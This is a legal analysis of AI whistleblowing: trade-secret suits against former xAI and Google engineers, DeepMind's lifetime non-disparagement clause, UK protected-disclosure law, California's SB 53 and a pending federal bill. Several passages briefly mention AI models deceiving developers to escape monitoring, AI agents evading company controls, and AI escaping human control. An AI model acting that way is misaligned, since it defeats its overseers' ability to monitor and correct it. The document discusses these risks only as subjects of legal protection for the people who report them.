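AI companies have used trade-secret law mainly against people who leave for competitors. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account after accepting a job at OpenAI. He had also sold $7 million of xAI stock, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing (Konduparty, 2026).

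On 2 September, before anyone had tried the allegations, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to:

- hand over, within three business days, the phones, computers, email and cloud accounts he had used since joining xAI, with their passwords, for up to 14 days of forensic examination;
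- answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days, and its lawyers' questions in person within ten;
- do no work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and not discuss the subject with anyone there, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information.

The order was due to expire on 7 October. It relied on the confidentiality agreement Li had signed in February 2024. It also forbade him to violate a certificate connected with his departure. Li could object to handing over material covered by attorney-client privilege. He also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and his lawyer worried that complying would force him to incriminate himself. The judge let him raise that objection to the searches and questions, but the restrictions on his work applied regardless.

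OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer before he started work, which hurt xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI because he could hardly have used xAI's code there. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Lin dismissed that lawsuit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any secrets.

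After the first dismissal, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate further. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), and the judge denied it. Two years earlier, former OpenAI employees had made similar complaints about OpenAI.

Smaller companies in the industry bring such cases too. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. A California judge barred one company from using or destroying information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring the other's employee.

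### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train such models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

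In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct a "calculated breach of trust". In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

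The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

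The 14 counts against Ding carried a combined maximum of 175 years in prison, and the seven that survived carried 70. His sentence was less than 2% of those 70 years. An engineer weighing the risk of disclosure has probably heard of the maximum before she learns what sentences judges usually impose.

### What an insider with a warning might learn from them

The allegations against Li and Ding concern large-scale copying for a competitor or a new business, and neither was trying to warn the public. A company that failed to respond to such copying would soon have few secrets left. Their cases are therefore poor evidence that AI companies use trade-secret law to suppress safety concerns, but they do show what a company can obtain from a court once it can point to copied files.

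For someone who has spoken to a journalist, the search of personal devices may be the most frightening part of a trade-secret claim. Li had to surrender every device and account he had used since joining xAI, and an examiner looking for source code could also come across private messages. A whistleblower's phone may hold the names of colleagues who helped her. A judge could limit the search to protect them, but the whistleblower would have to ask quickly, probably through a lawyer. Even if she were willing to risk her own money, she might refuse to talk to a reporter to protect her colleagues.

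The cases also give an insider a reason not to take documents. Loftus, Li and Ding all got into trouble over files, which leave records on a company's servers or cameras. California gives much more protection to what employees remember. As Beck Reed Riden explains, its courts reject the theory, accepted in some other states, that a person will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job. Publishing a secret from memory can still be misappropriation, but without documents it is harder for the company to prove what she took and for her to prove that her warning is true. Critics complained that the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter gave few details, and an insider without documents invites the same complaint.

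### Contracts that go further than the law

A company that cannot show that information is a trade secret can often rely on its contract instead. Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman found in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) that employees' confidentiality agreements almost always cover any information the employer regards as confidential, not only trade secrets. The tester's result might not legally qualify as a trade secret, because competitors could gain nothing from it, but revealing it could still breach her agreement.

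Hrdy and Seaman worried mainly that such agreements can work like bans on joining a competitor, and some judges have refused to enforce them for that reason. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they would have permanently kept a former employee of a trading firm out of his profession. This precedent helps the tester less than it helps people who want to change jobs, because a promise to keep one test result private does not stop her from earning a living.

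Broad definitions of secrecy also suit companies that want to avoid embarrassment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) quotes the legal scholars Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who observe that companies have learned to call awkward information a trade secret to stall requests for it. Katyal notes that courts have denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

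AI companies nevertheless have strong reasons to keep some things secret. The clearest case is a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can usually remove its safeguards with a little further training. The company cannot recall or correct the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, several involving insiders. A company that could not punish an employee for taking the weights would be careless with other people's safety and its investors' money.

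The argument also covers some safety work. If a tester published the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus, people who wanted those instructions could use the prompts to get them. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Staff may also write less candid reports if they expect newspapers to publish them.

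These reasons apply much less to the bare fact that a model failed. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, because a company can give different information to different audiences. They discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants, and suggest that companies can usually publish error rates without exposing the design. An AI company could similarly let its staff reveal that a model had failed a test for dangerous abilities, while sharing the prompts only with regulators and keeping the weights to itself. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything the employer considers confidential applies equally to all three.

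## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, joined under contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for life. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that they were pressing the company to remove the clause. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

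Google's contract is legally stronger than OpenAI's exit papers in one respect, because Google gave its staff something new, the job itself, in exchange for their promise. But no reported term ties the clause to equity. Google would also find it harder to carry out a threat to take back equity, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded and staff can sell their vested shares without the company's help.

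A former employee who breaks the clause therefore mainly risks a lawsuit. Under English law too, Google would have to prove its losses to win more than a token sum, so the legal bill is probably a greater risk to her than damages. The loser in an English court normally pays most of the winner's costs as well as their own, so a strong case costs less to defend than in the United States and a weak one costs much more.

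### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she came to believe that Google was complicit in Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza. She objected mainly to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government. Google says this work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks.

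*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes her attempts to raise the matter inside the company. After returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for classified work. Google signed a contract allowing this in late April 2026.

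*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October and gave her reasons in the press that week. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that she told the BBC she had decided to disregard the clause, which in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different".

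Her criticism relied on little confidential information. Both contracts were already public, and her own work was unrelated to them. An ordinary NDA would have allowed most of what she said, so the non-disparagement clause was the main legal obstacle.

In a later interview, she urged other employees to speak and argued that the real limits differ from the ones people imagine, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026). In terms of the first section's model, she thinks they overestimate q, the chance that the company will act against them. Her own case partly supports this, since Google backed down within about two weeks of her resignation. But by then she had been on the BBC, and a lawsuit would have drawn far more attention to her criticism. Someone who posts the same opinions to a few hundred readers lacks that protection.

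### What her colleagues found

A second DeepMind researcher resigned in October over military work, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). The two employees who spoke to the Post said the clause discouraged public discussion of the technology's risks. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one of them said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

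Two anonymous interviews are thin evidence that the clause kept many people quiet. The clause also cannot have deterred people before they discovered it in October 2026, and news of it may even have made some staff more cautious. The interviews do show that a ban can worry people who doubt that it is enforceable and who face no known threat to their equity.

A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also confirmed that it had recently changed its contracts for new recruits. According to Radar Digital, the new version no longer extends the ban beyond the end of employment, so recruits presumably still may not criticise Google in public while they work there. A ban during employment is less unusual, since British employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty anyway.

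Google did not change existing contracts, and the staff want it to amend those too. Contractually, a recruit who starts this month can therefore speak freely after leaving, while a researcher who has been at DeepMind for ten years, and knows far more about its work, cannot. Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. If it does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it.

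### Three ways to lift a ban

A company can promise not to enforce a clause, release people from it, or amend the contract to remove it. These options give an employee who wants to speak different legal rights, though they may sound alike to her.

A promise not to enforce the clause leaves it in the contract. English judges generally do not enforce a promise made for nothing in return. But under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a company that has clearly promised not to use a contractual right may not go back on that promise if the other person relied on it and breaking it would be unfair to her. The company can usually still withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice.

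The first difficulty with Google's statement is that news reports word it differently. International Business Times reports that Google "does not" enforce the restriction against former employees, which describes a practice. The A.V. Club reports that Google does not plan to enforce it, which is an intention. Breese reports that Google "will not" enforce it, which is a promise and the only version that would clearly help a former employee in court.

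Liguori would also have to show that she relied on the executive's statement. She can't have relied on it when she gave her first interviews in October, because the executive hadn't spoken yet. The time limit for suing over a broken contract in England is normally six years, so Google has until October 2032 to sue over those interviews. It is very unlikely to sue her now, but in principle the promise protects her later interviews better than her first ones. The executive was also addressing current staff, although the statement concerned people who had left, some of whom may know of it only from newspapers.

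A release ends the obligation itself, so the company cannot revive it after a change of management or a damaging interview. In England, a company that releases someone without getting anything in return must do so by deed, which has stricter formalities than a letter. Google could use a single deed to release everyone who has left. California requires only that a release be in writing, which made it easier for OpenAI to release most of its former staff by message in May 2024.

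An amended contract is the natural remedy for current employees. Both sides have to agree to it, but few employees would refuse. Many contracts state that changes must be in writing and signed, and in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018) the UK Supreme Court held that such a term is generally binding. If DeepMind's contracts contain one, an executive cannot amend them by announcing a change at a staff meeting. An amendment would also let employees check their contracts and see that the ban is gone.

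Suppose a former researcher expects a lawsuit from Google to cost her £300,000, and would pay up to £10,000 to publish her criticism. If she counts legal costs only when Google sues, she will publish if she thinks the chance of a lawsuit is below about 3.3%. At first she estimates it at 5% and stays silent. The executive's statement might lower her estimate to 2% for a mildly critical blog post, which she then publishes. For a warning that could delay an important product, she may suspect that Google would reconsider and estimate the chance at 4%. Her expected cost is then £12,000, so she stays silent. A promise not to enforce therefore encourages mild criticism more than criticism that would seriously hurt the company.

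Google can no longer enforce the clause after a release or a contract amendment, however angry it is. It could still accuse her of revealing confidential information. If she puts that risk at 1%, her expected cost is £3,000, and she publishes the warning as well as the blog post.

### When British law overrides the clause

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 limits the ban for British employees. It makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, however the agreement is worded and whenever it was signed. It also covers former employees. The rest of the ban survives. If an employee reports a danger in a way the Act protects and adds that the management is careless, section 43J protects the report but may not protect the remark about management.

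To qualify, she must disclose information. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that an allegation counts only if it contains enough specific facts. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, anywhere in the world. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, damage to the environment, danger to anyone's health or safety and, since April 2026, sexual harassment (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*).

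The recipient matters too. It is easiest to qualify by telling the employer or a lawyer. Reports to regulators on an official list, such as the Health and Safety Executive, need somewhat stronger grounds. To go to a newspaper, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

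- she has already told her employer or the listed regulator substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them;
- no regulator is listed for the subject, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

An employee can skip these conditions if the problem is exceptionally serious, but she must still believe the information is true, seek no gain and act reasonably. A judge or tribunal decides whether she met these requirements only after she has spoken. Beforehand, she can get only a lawyer's opinion on how they would rule.

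A pending case may clarify whether telling colleagues counts as telling the employer. Another DeepMind engineer handed out flyers in the London offices accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide, and emailed colleagues about its 2025 decision to drop a promise not to pursue certain weapons and surveillance. He says that Google unlawfully dismissed him and that his emails and flyers were whistleblowing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google disputes his account. Foxglove, which supports him, describes the same acts as raising concerns internally in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). His emails may be easier to defend as a way of informing his employer than flyers meant for fellow engineers.

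English judges can also silence someone before a trial if the company shows that it will probably win. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the Daily Telegraph from reporting harassment allegations against a businessman, largely because the employees concerned had signed NDAs. Two days later Peter Hain, a member of the House of Lords, used his freedom to speak in Parliament to name the man as Philip Green, the owner of Topshop. Such orders can't prevent this, but few employees with a warning to give know a member of the Lords who would speak for them.

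### Would a warning about lawful research qualify?

A British employee can make a protected disclosure about a danger to health or safety even if no law has been broken. This makes British law broader than the American rules on reports to the SEC and on trade secrets.

Suppose the tester from earlier sections works in London, and the test she saw the model fail shows that the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company decides to release it anyway. Even if the release is legal, her result is specific information about a danger to people's lives. If she tells the company and it does nothing, she has a good case for going to a newspaper, and section 43J would override both her NDA and her promise not to criticise. She should leave out the prompts that produced the instructions, because publishing them would make it much harder to argue that she acted reasonably.

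A researcher who fears that AI systems will soon build their own successors and escape human control has a harder case to make. Her forecast is an opinion, so she needs facts to support it, such as internal results or a plan to remove a safeguard. She must also reasonably believe that the danger is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. If the same test applied to the catastrophe, a researcher who put its chance at 10% would not meet it.

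She has a good answer, because the Act's test is whether someone's safety is likely to be endangered, and people are in danger well before harm becomes probable. A bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing, for example, is not safe. To help show that her belief is reasonable, she could also quote the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who warned on 30 November 2026 that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). But a cautious person may not want to test the argument with their own case.

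Liguori could argue for protection under the Act on the grounds that Google's military contracts endanger lives and that she raised this inside the company before she went to the press. It helps her that under the Act a worker can disclose information the listener already knows. But Section 43J probably would not protect her remark that she is "disgusted by Google", since it tells nobody about a danger, and a lifetime ban on criticism plainly covers it.

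### The new limits on NDAs

Parliament and the government have recently restricted NDAs further, mainly to protect victims of harassment and crime. The Employment Rights Act 2025 voids agreements that try to stop workers speaking about harassment or discrimination, as So explains. On 24 November 2026 Burnham announced that limits on NDAs would take effect in January 2027. From then on, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, despite any NDA they have signed. In new agreements between workers and employers, confidentiality clauses will be void where they would stop someone speaking about harassment they have experienced or seen at work. The government plans to set out next steps for freelancers in 2027.

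None of this helps the tester, who has seen a failed test but no harassment. The rule for workers also applies only to new agreements, which is why Sarah Wynn-Williams asked Burnham to make the ban retrospective. But an employee who reports sexual harassment can still rely on section 43J, whatever the date of her contract, if her report meets the conditions for a protected disclosure.

Making a clause void does not stop companies from using it. Georgina Calvert-Lee, an employment barrister, says she still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in settlement agreements, according to So. A company risks little by including a void clause if the only consequence is that a judge may ignore it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which disciplines solicitors in England and Wales, can put some pressure on the people who draft these terms, because a solicitor may face a disciplinary case over a clause that carries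 no risk for the client. Its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said in November that a client's interests never justify silencing people with a legitimate issue to raise, and that the regulator would act against misconduct.

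## California's frontier AI law and the federal whistleblower bill

The US has no general law like Britain's section 43J, and most US whistleblower laws do not help a researcher at a private company who has seen something dangerous but legal. LawAI, a research institute, writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped convince legislators that AI staff needed new protection. California passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and a broader bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

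### Whom and what SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The California law's special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries or deaths after a company loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The tester from earlier sections would qualify. An engineer who came across her result while doing other work probably would not, and neither would a contractor. The text does not mention former employees.

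An earlier draft of the law would have protected any employee, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The narrower wording leaves many employees unsure whether they are protected.

A covered employee can report a violation of the Act's own rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

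- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester's evidence that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus fits this definition well. Evidence that a chatbot had harmed 200 users in separate conversations would not fit, because no single incident would be large enough. The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so an employee worried about a lawful military contract could not rely on the Act.

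A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list does not include newspapers, state legislators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers and the public report safety incidents to that office. An employee who warns the office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore have chosen the wrong recipient.

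### What it does to contracts

SB 53 forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. A company can therefore break the law by signing such a contract with her, even if no one has yet tried to speak. Rule 21F-17 similarly lets the SEC act against the wording of a contract. But SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to a developer's safety reports and public statements, not its employment contracts, so an employee who objects to a contract may have to sue over it herself.

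The ban would have changed little in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers. The general release already let former staff give information to government agencies, and SB 53 does not stop a company from banning criticism in the press. The law also would not clearly have protected Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, because it prohibits retaliation against an employee for making a report, and he stood to lose his units for refusing to sign a contract.

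If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order, which the judge must grant if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. It could let her keep her job or perhaps stop the company from cancelling her units, whereas Meta used a temporary order to keep Sarah Wynn-Williams quiet. SB 53 does not mention arbitration, and federal law generally prevents states from banning agreements to arbitrate, so she might have to make her full case to an arbitrator.

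Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Luskin (2025) criticizes the Act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits these rules and the duty to tell staff about their rights. OpenAI published its longer policy on raising concerns in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, so the new duties may explain some of its detail.

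### The former xAI engineer's claim

The engineer's June 2026 lawsuit against xAI is an early test of how California law treats dismissed AI staff. According to Law360, the engineer was allegedly dismissed over warnings about discriminatory bias and safety in Grok. Law360's summary names no statute, but two California laws fit the allegations.

SB 53 could help if assessing or managing serious safety risks was part of the engineer's job and xAI acted after the law took effect. But it would not protect complaints about bias, because biased answers are not a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law, protects all employees who report to a manager or a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It would cover a complaint that Grok broke an anti-discrimination law, for example, but not one that it was merely unsafe.

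Another California law, SB 497, creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their making a report that section 1102.5 protects.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. Both bills were pending when Smulison described them in *The Future of AI Regulation* for the National Whistleblower Center, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

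The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or the company's size. They could report an "AI security vulnerability," which is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report an "AI violation," which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public health, public safety or national security.

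The last part of that definition is the bill's main advance, because it covers lawful conduct and has no minimum number of deaths. The person needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who can deal with it, but journalists are not on the list.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief, so an arbitration clause like Meta's could not keep her retaliation claim out of court. But the bill would not make it illegal to write such clauses or ask people to sign them.

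Under the federal bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but it takes the department's procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to complain. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could probably lose her claim by missing the 90-day deadline.

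Under the federal bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, including legal fees, and any other appropriate remedy. The bill does not mention equity. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill would probably let her recover vested equity and some unvested equity, but warn that there is little case law. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages.

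Whether "pay" includes equity matters a lot at AI companies. Suppose an OpenAI employee earns a $300,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in stock, the company's 2025 average. If retaliation keeps her out of work for a year, she loses $1.8 million. If "pay" means only salary, doubling it gives her $600,000, a third of her loss. She would have to persuade a judge to award the rest as compensation.

The federal bill prohibits discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee could argue that a company may not exclude her from a tender offer because she reported a danger. But like SB 53, the bill would not clearly help someone who lost equity by refusing to sign exit papers and had not reported anything.

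### Three narrower sets of rules

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, requires a statement about unlawful acts that OpenAI's non-disparagement clause omitted. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken an NDA to describe discrimination at Pinterest, campaigned for the Act. It protects employees who speak to anyone, including a newspaper, about workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve such conduct.

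The National Labor Relations Board's *McLaren Macomb* decision of February 2023 protects some speech about lawful conduct. A Michigan hospital had dismissed 11 workers and offered them severance agreements that banned statements harmful to the hospital. The board held that merely offering such broad terms was illegal because it discouraged workers from using their right to act together over working conditions. That right includes speaking to the press, but supervisors do not have it.

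The decision now has less support. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without deciding whether the board had been right to adopt its new rule. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew his predecessor's guidance on applying the decision broadly. Neither step overturned the rule, but a later board majority can overturn it.

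Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, former employees and contractors who report through internal channels or to an authority, and no contract can waive that protection. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. A person may go public if official reports have not led to adequate action in time, if the public faces an imminent danger, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation. The directive's ban on retaliation covers financial loss, which should include cancelled equity. But each EU country applies these rules through its own law, so they do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

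### A company secretly automates its research

Suppose an AI company announced in spring that AI agents did a fifth of its research. By autumn, a researcher there knows the agents do four-fifths and fears that staff will soon be unable to supervise them. The spring figure was accurate at the time, the company has said nothing since, and no law limits how fast it may automate.

SB 53 comes close to making the silence illegal. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, so repeating the old figure now could be a violation. A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. The researcher could report a breach of either duty if she reasonably believed the company had broken the law,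 even if she turned out to be wrong.

If she knows the company has broken no rule, she must base her claim to protection on the danger. Under SB 53, she would need to work in a safety role and have facts linking the automation to a catastrophe. The four-fifths figure is probably not enough. An internal report that agents had evaded the company's controls while staff could no longer check the agents' work would be much stronger evidence.

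S. 1792 would be easier for an employee to use than California's law because it covers a danger that AI "may" pose and lets her report it to a member of Congress as well as a regulator. She would still have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The company could also argue that the pace of its research is a trade secret and that disclosing it is not a "lawful act", the only kind the bill protects. Federal immunity for whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. A judge might reject the company's argument because it would undermine the bill's protection for reports of lawful dangers, but the bill's text is unclear on this point.

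Because automation could eliminate researchers' jobs, they might be able to argue under *McLaren Macomb* that it is a working condition they can discuss publicly. This argument would protect a complaint about job losses much better than the disclosure of an internal figure.

| Law | Regulator | Legislator | Newspaper | Her equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if she has a safety job and evidence of catastrophic risk | Congress unclear; state legislators no | No | Retaliation banned; equity not mentioned |
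| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Probably, if the company failed to respond properly | Congress, on the same condition | No | Probably recoverable, but not mentioned |
| Silenced No More Act | No | No | No | Not protected |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Only about working conditions | Only about working conditions | Only about working conditions | Possible remedy if she is not a supervisor |
| EU rules | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | As for a newspaper | Only for such a breach, and usually after an official report | Retaliation banned |

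No law in the table clearly lets her give the figure to a newspaper. The EU rules come closest, because a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without violating its wording. She could argue that secret automation defeats the AI Act's purpose, but the Act largely exempts research before a product reaches the market.

### Should the bill go further?

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, support S. 1792 but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". With those words in the bill, an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate, such as a committee meeting. The law for federal employees already protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers without this condition,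 and judges have had decades to interpret it. This is their strongest proposal because it would simplify the bill without protecting trivial complaints.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the bill should also cover outside evaluators who test a model without payment from its developer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so a researcher at an independent testing group might have no claim against an AI company that cut off her access. They point out that the SEC has long rewarded outsiders who report violations.

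Sayidali and colleagues' other main concern is people who have not yet spoken. They want Congress to ban silencing agreements in advance, as Rule 21F-17 does, and to add a sentence that expressly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation. The effect of that sentence would depend on how much more confident it made employees that they would win a retaliation claim.

The invented employee has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 10% chance that the company will cancel it if she speaks. She also faces a $100,000 legal bill and would accept a loss of up to $150,000 to be heard. If she thinks a judge would be 70% likely to restore the equity, her expected cost is $160,000 ($60,000 in equity plus the legal bill), so she stays silent. If the new sentence raised that chance to 90%, her expected cost would fall to $120,000, and she would speak. The advance ban would matter more for someone who, like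 Kokotajlo, had not yet reported anything.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for a single act, five times what D. E. Shaw paid the SEC. The group also proposes protecting employees from losing their visas in retaliation, and letting people go public after official channels have failed or when a danger is serious and imminent. The last proposal resembles British law, except that it would exclude classified information.

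Companies have reason to worry about leaks. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a trade-off between useful disclosures and legitimate trade secrets, though it concludes that the federal bill, S. 1792, protects employers' interests and is better than California's SB 53. California's attorney general must "strongly consider" trade-secret and security risks before passing an employee's report to legislators. S. 1792 contains no similar instruction for members of Congress, who cannot be sued for what they reveal in debate. Congress could address much of this concern by requiring employees to report secrets in confidence. The bill may also help companies keep their secrets, since it protects people who warn that a model's weights are easy to steal.

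Employers could also face needless lawsuits, because the bill's definition of AI includes much ordinary business software. A dispute over whether a scheduling program broke federal wage law could become an AI whistleblower case with double back pay. Gitau and colleagues want to copy California's rule that presumes retaliation within 90 days of a report, but this might tempt an employee who expects to be fired to file a weak report first.

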